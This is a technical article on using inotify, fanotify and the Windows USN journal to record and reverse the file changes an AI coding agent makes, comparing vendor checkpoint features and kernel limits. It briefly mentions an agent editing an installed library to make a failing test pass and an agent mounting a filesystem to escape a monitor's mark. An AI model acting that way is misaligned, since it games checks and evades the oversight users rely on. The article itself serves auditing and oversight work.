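# inotify, fanotify and the Windows USN journal as records of what an agent changed

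## What is a file-change feed, and what would a record of an agent's changes need from it?

A file-change feed, or change feed, is a stream of records in which an operating system reports changes to files or directories. Each record is called an event, and a program that reads the stream is called a listener. Backup programs, search indexers and virus scanners use change feeds to avoid repeatedly scanning a whole disk for differences. Linux has two change feeds, inotify and fanotify, and Windows has the update sequence number (USN) change journal.

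AI coding agents create another possible use for file-change feeds. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits them and runs shell commands to carry out a person's task. The directory tree it works in is the agent workspace. Afterwards, the person may want to know which files the agent changed and restore some of them.

A script of six commands, of the sort an agent might run while tidying a small project, will serve as the test case throughout.

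| | Command | Workspace before | Workspace after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `mkdir -p gen/api; touch gen/api/a.txt` | no `gen` directory | `gen/api/a.txt`, an empty file |
| 2 | `mv src/util.py src/helpers.py` | `src/util.py` | `src/helpers.py`, same content |
| 3 | `sed -i s/8080/9090/ config.yml` | `config.yml` with the lines `port: 8080` and `metrics: 9090` | `config.yml` with `port: 9090` and `metrics: 9090` |
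| 4 | `truncate -s 0 notes.md` | `notes.md`, several pages of text | `notes.md`, zero bytes long |
| 5 | `rm -r old` | `old/`, holding one file, `old/v1.py` | neither the directory nor the file |
| 6 | `mv draft.md /tmp/` | `draft.md` | no `draft.md`; the file is now `/tmp/draft.md`, outside the workspace |

### What an agent's own log leaves out

Most agents already log what they do, but the operating system's record is still useful because an agent's log may not show which files a shell command changed. The model acts on files only through tool calls, which the program around it (the harness) carries out. When the model calls an edit tool, the harness receives the path and the new text as arguments, so it can copy the old file before writing. When the model calls the shell tool, the harness passes a command string to a shell and gets back some output and an exit status, but no list of the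 files that changed.

The text of the command gives some information about what changed. `rm -r old` names a directory but not the files inside it. `sed -i s/8080/9090/ config.yml` names its file, but reversing the substitution would change both lines of `config.yml` to 8080 when only one of them started that way. A command such as `make` or `python build.py` may not name any file it changes, and its changes depend on code that the harness does not read.

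Vendors acknowledge the gap fairly openly in their 2026 documentation. According to Anthropic, its coding agent, Claude Code, creates a checkpoint at every user prompt, a saved state to which the user can rewind. Checkpoints cover only the edits that Claude makes through its file editing tools, and changes made by Bash commands "cannot be undone through rewind". The rewind menu offers to restore code only where a checkpoint has tracked changes to revert. If a turn consisted only of the six commands above, the user would therefore have no option to restore the files.

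A rewind undoes a change made by `sed -i` only if the Write, Edit or NotebookEdit tool had also modified the same file in the main conversation. In its guide to the Claude Agent SDK, the toolkit for building agents on the same machinery, Anthropic explains that the software backs up a file just before one of those tools modifies it. Restoring that backup removes the shell's change along with the tool's. A rewind can therefore reverse command 3 only if the agent had also edited `config.yml` in this way.

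Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, makes much the same distinction. According to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, agents can change files through editing tools, terminal commands, scripts and tools connected over MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services). The editor's list of pending edits, called the working set, includes only changes from supported edit tools. Restoring a checkpoint does not reverse completed terminal commands. For the rest, Microsoft directs users to Git, the version control system. That is sensible, but Git only compares the present files with the last commit, normally leaves out files the project has told it to ignore, and does not record which program made an uncommitted change.

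Other products copy the whole project, so it doesn't matter which tool made a change. Salesforce says its Agentforce coding assistant saves a checkpoint after each tool use, including commands, in a shadow Git repository (a second repository that doesn't affect the user's own). Google's *Checkpointing* describes a similar full snapshot for Gemini CLI, which is off by default. When enabled, Gemini CLI takes the snapshot when the user approves a tool that modifies files, such as `write_file` or `replace`.

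Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, falls somewhere between. *Checkpoints and /rollback* describes an opt-in system that takes a snapshot before file edits and before a fixed list of shell commands, including `rm`, `mv`, `sed -i`, `truncate`, `dd` and output redirects. The list covers five of the six commands in the test script but not `python build.py`, so running it doesn't trigger a snapshot, whatever the build script deletes. The system takes at most one snapshot per directory per turn, skips directories with more than 50,000 files and leaves out files over 10 MB by default.

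Restoring raises a further problem. By default, Nous Research explains, a rollback skips any file whose content does not match what the agent's own edit tools last wrote, so as to protect the user's edits. A file that only `sed` has touched fails that test too. On the documented rule the agent's own shell change stays in place unless the user asks for a full restore, which overwrites the user's edits as well. (If the agent has written nothing through its edit tools in that project, the software falls back to the full restore by itself.)

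GitHub has apparently changed how it handles this trade-off in Copilot CLI, its terminal agent. One GitHub guide describes a snapshot of the entire workspace at every prompt and warns that a rewind reverts both shell changes and the user's manual edits. Another GitHub page describes a rewind that restores only the files Copilot changed and leaves the user's later edits alone. But that page still includes the old warning about the entire workspace, so it doesn't make clear what happens to a file that Copilot changed through the shell.

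### Names, inodes and mounts

The operating system treats a file and its name as separate things, and a reader needs to know this to judge what a change feed reports.

On Linux each file has an inode, the filesystem's own object for it. Debian's *inode(7)*, a page of the Linux reference manual, lists what an inode holds: an identifying number, the file's type and permissions, its owner, its size, several timestamps. The name is absent from the list, because names belong to directories. A directory entry is a name in a directory that points to an inode. It is also what people mean by a hard link, though they mostly use that term when one inode has several entries. A small example:

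```
echo "call Ana" > todo.txt
ln todo.txt spare.txt
```

The second command adds another name for the same inode without copying any data. The inode's link count is now 2, and the two names have equal status. If an agent runs `truncate -s 0 spare.txt`, `todo.txt` becomes empty too. If it runs `rm todo.txt` instead, that name disappears, the link count falls to 1, and the text remains under `spare.txt`.

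So deletion at this level removes a name. According to Debian's *unlink.2*, the manual page for the system call behind `rm`, the file itself is deleted only when it has no names left and no process has it open. A process refers to an open file by a number called a file descriptor. As long as one descriptor remains open, the inode and its content survive, even if no directory has a name for them.

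Hard links turn up in ordinary projects. The JavaScript package manager pnpm hard-links files into place, and Anthropic gives these files as an example of what a rewind in Claude Code will skip. Skipping them is understandable, since a write through one name changes the file under all its other names, including any outside the workspace.

A filesystem is a self-contained store of inodes and directory entries, typically on one disk partition, though some exist only in memory. Inode numbers are unique only within one filesystem, so hard links cannot cross between filesystems, as Debian notes. A mount attaches a filesystem to the directory tree at a particular directory. One filesystem can have several mounts. For example, a container might show the workspace as `/work` while the host shows the same files under `/home/ana/project`. Windows uses "volume" for roughly what Linux users call a filesystem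 on a partition.

The operations behind command 6 of the script depend on where `/tmp` is. If it is on the same filesystem as the workspace, `mv` only has to change directory entries, and the inode stays the same. On many Linux machines, `/tmp` is a separate filesystem. There, `mv` in effect copies the file across and then deletes the original, according to Linux man-pages' *inotify(7)*. The user sees the same result either way, but a change feed reports the underlying operations, which differ.

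### Five requirements for a usable record

Suppose someone wants to review what the script did and reverse part of it. The record would have to supply five things.

1. Every changed path. This includes `old/v1.py`, which no command mentions, and `/tmp/draft.md`, which lies outside the workspace.

2. The kind of change: creation, renaming, a change of content, truncation, deletion, a change of permissions. `notes.md` and `old/v1.py` both lost their text, but one of them still exists as an empty file, and repairing it is a different job.

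3. The order. Undoing a series of changes generally means working backwards through it. If the agent had moved `draft.md` away and then written a new `draft.md`, someone who moved the old file back first would overwrite the new one.

4. The process responsible. An agent rarely has a workspace to itself. The user's editor saves files in it, a formatter rewrites them, a development server writes logs, a second agent may be at work on another task. Establishing which process, and so which agent or person, made a change is attribution. The designs from GitHub and Nous Research show what its absence costs, since software that cannot tell the agent's `sed` from the user's typing has to revert both or spare both.

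5. The earlier content: the bytes each file held before the change, with its permissions and other metadata where those matter.

Path, kind, order and process are together enough to know what happened, but whether they are enough to reverse it depends on the change. Someone who knows that `src/util.py` became `src/helpers.py` can rename it back, and someone who knows that the agent created `gen/api/a.txt` can delete it. The lost text of `notes.md` can't be restored from an event, even one with the right path, the exact time and the agent's process number, because the event doesn't contain the text.

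None of the three interfaces keeps that content. Microsoft's *Change Journal Records* says that the Windows journal logs the fact of a change and the reason for it but "does not record enough information to allow reversing the change". The omission is deliberate, because a backup program or a search indexer only needs to know which files to read again and can read their new content from the disk. Undoing an agent's work requires the old content, and a notification that a file has changed arrives after the change. The old content therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as a baseline, which is a copy of the workspace stored before the agent started.

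### A queue in memory and a journal on disk

inotify is the older and simpler of the Linux interfaces. A listener places a watch on a file or directory and then reads events about it, and these events, according to Linux man-pages, carry no information about the user or process that caused them.

fanotify lets a listener place a mark on a single file or directory, on a mount or on a whole filesystem. Linux man-pages' *fanotify(7)* documents a process number in each event. It also dates the support for creation, deletion and move events to Linux 5.1, so on older kernels fanotify cannot report half of what the test script does.

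NTFS, the standard Windows filesystem, keeps one USN change journal per volume. According to Microsoft, NTFS adds a record for each change, with a description of the change and the name of the file or directory. A record's position in the journal is its update sequence number (USN).

The Linux interfaces and the Windows journal differ most in what happens when no program is listening. With inotify and fanotify, the kernel queues events in memory for one listener. It creates the queue when the listener asks for it, so the queue never contains earlier changes. Reading an event removes it from the queue. If the listener crashes during the agent's session, the kernel discards the queue and, for inotify, all the watches, and a replacement listener starts from nothing. The queue also has a maximum length by default. If events arrive faster than the listener reads them, the queue fills up and the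 kernel drops the excess, which is called queue overflow.

A lasting record from inotify or fanotify therefore requires a listener that starts before the agent's first command, runs until after its last, and writes the events to disk itself, preferably somewhere the agent cannot reach.

NTFS writes its journal to disk whether or not any program is reading it. A program can note the current USN before the agent starts, exit, and run again hours later to read every record from that position on. Microsoft presents this as the purpose of the design. A backup program could use Windows directory notifications instead, but it would have to run at all times.

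The journal records changes only while it is active on the volume, and an administrator can delete it. NTFS may also discard old records to save space, according to Microsoft. When the Windows indexing service detects that records it needed are gone, it indexes the whole volume again, as it would without a journal.

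## How does inotify work, and how much of a workspace can it watch?

Inotify reports only on files and directories that have a watch. To record an agent's session, a listener must therefore watch every directory in the workspace before the agent's first command, and add a watch to each directory the agent creates later. The kernel caps the number of watches per user, and an agent can put files into a new directory before the listener can watch it.

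Inotify first appeared in Linux 2.6.13, in 2005. It replaced dnotify, which could watch only directories and, according to Linux Journal's *Kernel Korner*, needed an open file descriptor for each one.

### Creating an instance, adding watches, reading events

A listener starts by calling `inotify_init`, which creates an inotify instance with its own event queue in the kernel and returns a file descriptor for reading that queue. The newer `inotify_init1` also accepts flags, including one that makes a read return immediately instead of waiting when the queue is empty (Linux man-pages, *inotify_init(2)*).

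The listener then calls `inotify_add_watch` once for each file or directory it will watch. It passes the instance's file descriptor, a path and a mask whose bits select the kinds of event to report. The kernel follows the path to an inode and attaches the watch there. According to the Linux man page *inotify_add_watch(2)*, the listener needs read permission on the file or directory. The call returns a watch descriptor, an integer that identifies this watch in later events.

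After that, the listener repeatedly calls `read` on the instance's file descriptor. Each call returns one or more events, each a `struct inotify_event` with five fields. The right-hand column shows the event for the first step of the test script, in which `mkdir -p` creates `gen` in the workspace's top directory.

| Field | Content | Value when `gen` appears |
|---|---|---|
| `wd` | the watch descriptor | 1, the watch on the top directory |
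| `mask` | bits for the kind of event | `IN_CREATE` and `IN_ISDIR` |
| `cookie` | a number that links the two events of a rename | 0 |
| `len` | the length of the name field in bytes | 16 |
| `name` | the name within the watched directory | `gen` |

The length is 16 although `gen` has three letters, because the kernel's inotify code (McCutchan and Love, *fs/inotify_user.c*) pads each name with zero bytes to a multiple of the structure's size, which is 16 bytes. The structure has no field for the time of the change, so a listener can only record when it read the event. It also has no field for the process that made the change.

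A watch on a directory covers the directory and the files directly inside it. For a record of changes, these are the events that matter:

| Event | What happened | Where it occurs in the test script |
|---|---|---|
| `IN_CREATE` | a new file, directory or link appeared in a watched directory | command 1, `gen` |
| `IN_MODIFY` | a process wrote to a file or truncated it | command 4, `notes.md` |
| `IN_CLOSE_WRITE` | a process closed a file it had opened for writing | command 4, after the truncation |
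| `IN_ATTRIB` | permissions, owner, timestamps or link count changed | command 1, if `touch` sets a time on a file in a watched directory |
| `IN_MOVED_FROM`, `IN_MOVED_TO` | a name left one directory and arrived in the same or another one | command 2, `util.py` and `helpers.py` |
| `IN_DELETE` | a name disappeared from a watched directory | command 5, `v1.py` and then `old` |
| `IN_DELETE_SELF`, `IN_MOVE_SELF` | someone deleted or moved the watched object itself | command 5, the watch on `old` |

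The mask can also select events for opening and reading files. A listener that records changes would normally leave those out, since a single `grep -r` opens every file in the workspace and would fill the queue with events about unchanged files.

The kernel discards a new event if it matches the last one in the queue, so some events never reach the listener. In Debian's copy of the kernel source file *inotify_fsnotify.c*, two events match if they have the same mask, watch descriptor and name. If a build script writes 500 lines to `build.log` with a separate `write` call for each while the listener is busy, the queue may hold a single `IN_MODIFY` event for all 500. If the script alternates between two log files, consecutive events differ and the kernel queues every one.

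Because of this merging, a program can't use inotify to count file events reliably, according to Linux man-pages. Merging has little effect on a list of changed paths, since one event is enough to add `build.log` to it. The remaining events stay in order because the kernel merges only consecutive events.

### Turning a watch descriptor into a path

An inotify event never contains a full path. It contains a number and a name, and the listener has to keep its own table of which number belongs to which directory. For a small project the table might begin like this:

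```
1   /home/ana/project
2   /home/ana/project/src
3   /home/ana/project/old
```

When an event arrives with `wd` 2 and the name `util.py`, the listener looks up 2, joins the two parts and gets `/home/ana/project/src/util.py`.

The table goes out of date when the agent renames a directory. If the agent runs `mv src lib`, the watch stays in place and keeps its number because it belongs to the inode. The next change to `helpers.py` arrives with `wd` 2, and a listener that has not updated its table will record it under `src`, which no longer exists. The listener has to update the entries for `src` and all the directories below it. It can do this correctly if it processes the events in order, because all the watches in one instance share one ordered queue.

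Symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another path, cause a different error because `inotify_add_watch` follows them by default. The kernel keeps only one watch per inode in each instance, so if `docs/src` is a symbolic link to `src`, a listener that tries to watch both gets the number 2 for each. If the listener then writes `docs/src` into its table at 2, it will record every later change in `src` under the wrong path. The second call also replaces the first call's mask. Since Linux 4.18, a listener can use the `IN_MASK_CREATE` flag to make the second call fail instead. It can also be set not to follow links.

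When the agent deletes a watched directory, the kernel removes the watch and queues an `IN_IGNORED` event with the watch's number. Earlier events with the same number may still be in the queue, so the listener should keep the watch's table entry until it has read `IN_IGNORED`.

In principle, the kernel could give that number to a new watch while the old events are still unread, and the listener would then assign them to the wrong directory. Linux man-pages lists this as a known bug. It is close to harmless, because the kernel assigns numbers in increasing order and starts again only after about 2.1 billion. A listener on a workspace of 6,200 directories would have to set up all its watches more than 300,000 times before a number was reused. The manual mentions no reports of the bug in real applications, and as of Linux 3.15 kernel developers had not fixed it.

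### One watch per directory

A watch on a directory does not cover its subdirectories. To watch a whole workspace, a listener has to walk the tree and call `inotify_add_watch` for every directory it finds. Files don't need their own watches, so the number of watches depends on the number of directories, which `find . -type d | wc -l` counts.

In most projects, most of the watches are for dependencies. Suppose a JavaScript project has 200 directories of its own and another 6,000 in `node_modules`, the folder where the package manager installs third-party code. The listener needs 6,200 watches, and 97% of them are for dependencies.

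The walk takes time as well. A commenter on the wingolog blog post *correct or inotify* reported that listing a home directory with 1.5 million files took 35 seconds on a laptop with a fast solid-state disk. Most workspaces are far smaller, but the harness still has to delay the agent's first command until the walk is finished. Otherwise, the agent may change directories that the listener hasn't reached yet.

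### The limits and the memory behind them

Linux limits how many inotify watches and instances each user can have, through the settings `max_user_watches` and `max_user_instances`. An administrator can read and change both under `/proc/sys/fs/inotify/`.

From 2005, the default limit on watches was 8,192. In the kernel patch *inotify*, Long (2020) called this too small for many modern uses and collected the values that projects and users had chosen instead. Visual Studio Code used 524,288, Dropbox's support pages gave 100,000, and one user of a synchronisation tool had raised the limit to 2,000,000.

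With the patch, the kernel sets the default limit at startup by dividing 1% of addressable memory by the estimated memory each watch uses, with a minimum of 8,192 and a maximum of 1,048,576. The change went into Linux 5.11. Ubuntu 20.04 still had the old default of 8,192, according to Coder's *inotify watch limits*, so an agent on an older server may reach that limit.

Most of the memory a watch uses is taken up by the inode. Long explains that each watch adds a small structure to the inode and pins the inode so that the kernel can't drop it from memory. The patch estimates the total as the size of that structure plus twice the size of a basic inode, to allow for the extra data each filesystem attaches. According to the patch, a 64-bit machine reaches the maximum at about 128 GB of memory, which works out at roughly 1.3 kB per watch. Coder, which makes software for remote development environments,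 gives a figure of about 1 kB and notes that the kernel can't swap this memory to disk.

At 1.3 kB per watch, the defaults come out roughly as follows:

| Memory | Default watch limit | Listeners that could each watch 6,200 directories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB or less | 8,192 | 1 |
| 4 GB | 32,800 | 5 |
| 8 GB | 65,500 | 10 |
| 16 GB | 131,000 | 21 |
| 128 GB or more | 1,048,576 | 169 |

Memory is not really the obstacle, since 6,200 watches take up about 8 MB.

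When a user has reached the limit, `inotify_add_watch` fails with the error `ENOSPC`. Linux also uses that code for a full disk, and many programs print its standard message, "No space left on device", so a person who sees it may well look for large files to delete. Watchexec's *Linux inotify limits* lists several versions of the message from different tools, including `tail`.

The default limit on inotify instances is 128. Love set this value in July 2005, after what he called a mistaken change to 8 (Love 2005, *inotify*), and the current source code still uses it. At the limit, `inotify_init` fails with `EMFILE`, which it also returns when a process has too many files open.

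### Several programs under one user ID

All programs running under one account count toward the same watch limit, as JetBrains' *Inotify Watches Limit (Linux)* notes. Programs can't share watches, so if an editor and a listener both watch `src`, the kernel counts two watches.

Running several agents multiplies the number of watches needed. If three agents each work in their own copy of the JavaScript project, each with its own `node_modules`, and a listener watches each copy, the listeners need 18,600 watches in total. If the user's editor also watches everything in all three copies, the total is 37,200, more than the default limit on a machine with 4 GB of memory.

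A user of Cursor, an AI code editor, reported on its forum that they had run out of watches on Linux. Their limit was 65,536, and with a workspace of four folders open, Cursor's own processes held about 65,532. When the user then started Vite, a development server that also watches files, it failed at once with `ENOSPC`. After they set the editor to ignore `node_modules` and the build folders and reloaded it, the total fell to about 193. This is one person's account of one machine, but the numbers fit the way the limit works, and they show how much of the demand can come from folders that people rarely look at.

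Excluding those folders is a sensible fix for an editor but riskier for a record of an agent's changes, because agents sometimes change files in them. An agent that can't get a test to pass may edit the installed copy of a library, and a listener that skips `node_modules` won't record that edit.

When no watches are left, the next request fails, whether or not the program making it caused the shortage. A listener that starts after the editor may get watches on only part of the workspace. Or it may get them all at first and run out an hour later, when the agent installs a package with 900 directories. In both cases its existing watches keep working, and the record looks normal apart from the missing directories. A listener should therefore treat `ENOSPC` as a gap in the record and log which directories it couldn't watch.

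Instances run out in a similar way. According to JetBrains' *Inotify Instances Limit (Linux)*, the default limit used to be high enough, but more and more programs use inotify, and an editor's file watcher can't start if no instances are left. Containers can make the shortage worse. Khorenko (2021) addresses this in *ve/fs/inotify*, a change to the kernel of the Virtuozzo container system. The containers had no user namespaces, which would have given each one a separate set of user IDs. The kernel therefore treated the same user ID in different containers as one user, and together the containers quickly reached the limit of 128 instances. Several agents running as root in such containers would have the same problem.

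Virtuozzo responded by removing the default limit on instances. Butt instead changed the main kernel to count each instance's memory toward the memory limit of the group of processes that created it, so an administrator can raise the instance limit to its maximum and rely on each group's memory limit.

Linux man-pages describes both limits as applying to a real user ID, the account that started a program. But McCutchan and Love's code counts by effective user ID, the account whose rights the program is using, with a separate count in each user namespace. For most programs the two IDs are the same.

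A harness can protect its listener by running it under a separate account with read access to the workspace, whichever ID the kernel counts. The listener then has its own allowance, which a development server that the agent starts can't use up.

### The new-directory race

Command 1 of the test script was `mkdir -p gen/api; touch gen/api/a.txt`. When it starts, the listener has a watch on the workspace's top directory and obviously none on `gen`. If the agent's shell is faster than the listener, this happens:

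| Step | The agent's shell | The listener | Event in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | creates `gen` | waits for events | `IN_CREATE`, `gen` |
| 2 | creates `gen/api` | wakes up | none, because `gen` has no watch |
| 3 | creates `gen/api/a.txt` | reads the event for `gen` | none, because `gen/api` has no watch |
| 4 | has finished | adds a watch on `gen` | none |

The listener now has a watch on `gen`, but nothing further happens there, and the record shows only that the agent created a directory. On another run the listener might be quick enough to record `gen/api` or even `a.txt`, so the same program can produce different records of the same command.

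The race affects only directories that appear after the initial walk, but agents create many of these. Installing packages, unpacking an archive and switching to another Git branch can each add hundreds of directories in a second or two. The problem is worse for a directory that the agent moves into the workspace from elsewhere, because it may already contain files and subdirectories when it arrives.

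Linux man-pages recommends adding the watch first and scanning the directory immediately afterwards. In the example, the listener adds a watch on `gen`, lists its contents and finds `api`. It then does the same for `api` and finds `a.txt`. If the listener scanned first, it would miss any file that appeared between the scan and the watch. When the watch is added first, such a file may be reported by both the watch and the scan, and the listener only has to discard the duplicate.

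A scan finds what exists at that moment, so some of the history is gone:

- If the agent created a file and deleted it before the scan, nothing shows that it existed. An agent might make a directory, write a short script there, run it and delete the script. The record would contain the script's effects elsewhere in the workspace but no sign of the script.
- If a program wrote `a.tmp` and renamed it to `a.txt`, the scan finds only `a.txt`.
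- The scan gives no order for the files it finds, beyond what their timestamps suggest, and any program that owns a file can set its modification time.
- If the agent has already deleted the whole directory, `inotify_add_watch` fails because the path no longer exists. The record then contains the creation and deletion of the directory and nothing about its contents.

In a message titled *Things I wish I'd known about Inotify*, Kerrisk (2014), who maintained the manual pages, asked inotify's developers to check a draft of the warnings now in the manual. He had found "a very big gap" between knowing what the calls do and using them reliably.

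A programmer writing on wingolog concluded, after a day of trying, that nobody can build a correct recursive monitor with inotify. Two of his reasons are that the kernel may drop events when the queue is full, and that by the time a listener reads an event about a file, the name may belong to a different file or to none. He is right about the second, which matters if the listener needs to copy the file but matters less if it only records the name.

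His remaining reason is weaker. He argues that each subdirectory needs its own instance, and that a listener therefore can't tell whether a file appeared before or after someone renamed the directory above it. But one instance can hold many watches and put their events in a single ordered queue, so this problem goes away for directories that already have watches. It remains for new directories, where the earliest changes produce no events to order.

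A commenter on the post, Helge Bahmann, replied that this is a misuse of the interface. In his view, inotify exists to help a program catch up with the current state of a set of files, and an event is a signal to rescan whatever the change might have affected. A search index can work that way. Bahmann suggested tracing processes to get an ordered log of activity, since there are far fewer processes than files.

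## What does fanotify's coverage of a whole mount or filesystem add?

A listener needs only one fanotify mark on a filesystem to receive events from every directory in it, including those the agent creates later. It doesn't have to add a watch to each directory, which eliminates the race between creating a directory and watching it. However, the listener needs administrator rights and also receives events about everything else on the filesystem, and some filesystems don't support this kind of mark.

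inotify's poor scaling prompted the idea. Edge (2017), in *Superblock watch for fsnotify*, reported on a developers' summit where Amir Goldstein proposed an efficient way to report every change in a large filesystem. (A superblock is the kernel's object for one filesystem.) Goldstein went on to write many of the fanotify features that a record of an agent's changes would use.

### Inode, mount and filesystem marks

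A listener first calls `fanotify_init`, which creates a notification group, fanotify's equivalent of an inotify instance. The listener then adds marks with `fanotify_mark`, passing a path and a mask of the events it wants. Linux man-pages' *fanotify_mark(2)* describes three main scopes for a mark:

| Scope | What the mark covers | Create, delete, move and attribute events |
|---|---|---|
| inode (the default) | one file or directory and, with the flag `FAN_EVENT_ON_CHILD`, the files directly inside that directory | yes |
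| mount (`FAN_MARK_MOUNT`) | every file and directory, as reached through one mount | no |
| filesystem (`FAN_MARK_FILESYSTEM`) | every file and directory in the filesystem, through any mount | yes |

An inode mark works much like an inotify watch, so the JavaScript project would again need 6,200 of them.

A mount mark can't report creation, deletion, moves or attribute changes, and `fanotify_mark` fails with the error `EINVAL` if the mask includes any of them. This is because these events carry no path, according to a comment in the kernel source that Goldstein edited in May 2026. In kernel code a path includes the mount that the process used, so without a path the kernel can't determine whether a change came through the marked mount.

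A programmer can make the call succeed by removing those events from the mask, but the record then omits much of what the test script did. The table assumes that the workspace and `/tmp` are on the same filesystem, and it leaves out open and read events.

| Command | With a mount mark | With a filesystem mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1, `mkdir` and `touch` | closing of `a.txt` after writing | creation of `gen`, `api` and `a.txt`, then the closing |
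| 2, rename `util.py` | nothing | `util.py` leaves `src`, `helpers.py` arrives there |
| 3, `sed -i` | writing and closing of a temporary file | the same, plus the temporary file's creation and its move to `config.yml` |
| 4, `truncate` | closing of `notes.md` after writing | modification and closing of `notes.md` |
| 5, `rm -r old` | nothing | deletion of `v1.py` and `old` |
| 6, `mv draft.md /tmp/` | nothing | `draft.md` leaves the workspace and arrives in `/tmp` |

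A full change feed therefore needs a filesystem mark, or an inode mark on every directory. For command 6, the filesystem mark also reports where the file went, which inotify watches on the workspace cannot do. If `/tmp` is a separate filesystem, the listener needs a second mark there, which it can normally add to the same group.

The setup takes two calls:

```
fd = fanotify_init(FAN_REPORT_DFID_NAME_TARGET, O_RDONLY);
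fanotify_mark(fd, FAN_MARK_ADD | FAN_MARK_FILESYSTEM,
              FAN_CREATE | FAN_DELETE | FAN_MOVE | FAN_ATTRIB |
              FAN_MODIFY | FAN_CLOSE_WRITE | FAN_ONDIR,
              AT_FDCWD, "/home/ana/project");
```

The path in the second call only selects the filesystem, so passing `/home` would have the same effect if it is on the same filesystem. `FAN_ONDIR` is easy to forget, and without it the listener receives a creation event for `a.txt` but not for the directories `gen` and `api`.

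### What an event contains

Every fanotify event starts with a fixed structure, `fanotify_event_metadata`. Linux man-pages documents these fields, apart from one that is unused:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `event_len` | the length of the whole event, and so the distance to the next one |
| `vers` | the version of the structure |
| `metadata_len` | the length of the fixed part |
| `mask` | bits for the kinds of event |
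| `fd` | an open file descriptor for the file, or the value `FAN_NOFD` |
| `pid` | the number of the process responsible |

As with inotify, there is no field for the time of the change.

fanotify originally identified files through the `fd` field, which held a descriptor the kernel had opened for the listener. This suited virus scanners, which need to read the content immediately. An open descriptor is of little use for a deletion, and groups that identify files this way can't request create, delete or move events.

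For those, the listener must create a group that identifies files by file handle. A file handle is an opaque identifier for a file or directory within one filesystem. In such a group, `fd` is always `FAN_NOFD`, and the handles are in information records that come after the fixed structure. Each record contains its type, its length, an identifier for the filesystem (the fsid) and a handle. Some types also have a name after the handle. The kernel doesn't guarantee the order of the records, so a listener has to check each one's type.

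The flags passed to `fanotify_init` determine which records arrive:

- `FAN_REPORT_DFID_NAME` adds a record with the handle of the parent directory and the name of the entry in it. If an event concerns a directory itself, such as a change to its permissions, the record has that directory's own handle and the name `.` instead.
- `FAN_REPORT_TARGET_FID` adds a second record to create, delete and move events, with the handle of the file or directory that the name refers to. Linux man-pages' *fanotify_init(2)* requires the parent, name and file-handle flags alongside it, and `FAN_REPORT_DFID_NAME_TARGET` is shorthand for the whole set.

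fanotify can merge consecutive events about the same object from the same process into one event, with a bit in `mask` for each kind of change. If a script creates `x.tmp` and immediately deletes it, the listener may read a single event with both the `FAN_CREATE` and `FAN_DELETE` bits. The bits have no order, so the event looks the same as one for a script that deleted an existing `x.tmp` and created a new one. inotify merges only identical events, so it would have reported the creation and deletion separately.

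Events vary in length because they contain names, and a read fails if the buffer is too small for the next event. Programs can query the number of bytes waiting, but according to the Linux kernel changelog, fanotify counted only the fixed part of each event until a fix in July 2026. Linux man-pages recommends a large buffer, such as 4,096 bytes.

### From a handle and a name to a path

The event for `a.txt` contains the handle of its directory and the name `a.txt`. To get a full path, a listener can open the directory by passing the handle to the system call `open_by_handle_at`, and then get the directory's path from the kernel.

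Looking up a handle gives the directory's current path, which may not be its path at the time of the event. Linux man-pages warns that the object may no longer be at the reported location when the listener receives the event. Suppose the agent writes `src/new.py` and then runs `mv src lib`. A listener that looks up the handle after the rename will record the write as `lib/new.py`, a path that didn't exist when the agent wrote the file. Command 5 is worse, because the event for `v1.py` contains the handle of `old`, and a moment later `rm` deletes `old` as well. The listener then has only the name `v1.py` and a handle it can't open.

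A listener can avoid both errors by keeping its own table of directory handles and paths, as an inotify listener does with watch descriptors. It fills the table before the agent starts and then updates it from the events, in order. With `FAN_REPORT_TARGET_FID`, the events contain everything needed to extend the table to new directories. For command 1, with H1, H7 and so on standing for the real handles:

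| Change | Parent handle | Name | Own handle | Path from the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the agent creates `gen` | H1, the workspace | `gen` | H7 | `gen` |
| the agent creates `api` | H7 | `api` | H8 | `gen/api` |
| the agent creates `a.txt` | H8 | `a.txt` | H9 | `gen/api/a.txt` |

The fanotify listener can work this out even if it reads the events a minute later, after the agent has deleted all three. A slow inotify listener would have recorded only `gen`.

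The listener still has to walk the tree once to build the table, but a directory missing from the table is less serious than a missing watch, because its events still arrive and the listener can store the raw handle and try to resolve it later. Gaps will occur when the agent moves an existing directory into the workspace, since the event contains the handle of that directory but not those of its subdirectories. The listener must either scan the directory after the move or keep a table of the whole filesystem from the start.

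### Development by kernel version

fanotify acquired these features over about fifteen years, so what a listener can record depends on the kernel.

| Linux version | Addition |
|---|---|
| 2.6.36 and 2.6.37 | the interface itself, present in the first release and enabled in the second |
| 4.20 | filesystem marks |
| 5.1 | groups that use file handles; create, delete, move and attribute events |
| 5.9 | parent handles and names |
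| 5.13 | limited use without administrator rights |
| 5.17 | `FAN_RENAME`, a single event with the old and new names; the handle of the created, deleted or moved object |
| 5.19 and 6.0 | marks that don't hold inodes in memory; better ignore masks |
| 6.14 | events for attaching and detaching mounts, according to Linux man-pages |
| 6.16 | filesystem and mount marks inside user namespaces |

From Linux 5.1 to 5.8, a delete event identified only the directory, so a listener could tell that something had disappeared from `old` but had to compare the directory with an earlier listing to find out what. In slides from 2024, SUSE, which employs fanotify's maintainer, Jan Kara, describes fanotify as having reached feature parity with inotify through its directory events. However, fanotify has matched inotify in recording deletions by name only since 5.9.

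A kernel can also support features that were introduced in a later version. Developers copied several of these features into older long-term releases, so 5.10.220 and 5.15.154 both have `FAN_RENAME`. A listener should try the flags it wants and check for an error.

An agent with the right to mount filesystems could mount a second filesystem over a directory in the workspace, and a mark on the first filesystem would not cover files written there. In *fanotify*, Szeredi (2025) added events that report such a mount. They need a separate group, which can receive no other kind of event, and a mark on a mount namespace, the set of mounts that a group of processes sees. The date for mount events may be slightly wrong. The Linux kernel changelog dates the change to 5 February 2025, a few days after developers stopped accepting new features for 6.14, which suggests that it first appeared in 6.15.

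### Privileges, and agents in containers

Linux divides root's powers into capabilities, and mount and filesystem marks require the broadest one, `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. A coding agent's harness normally runs under the user's own account and doesn't have this capability. To use a filesystem mark, the vendor or the user would have to install a separate service that runs with administrator rights.

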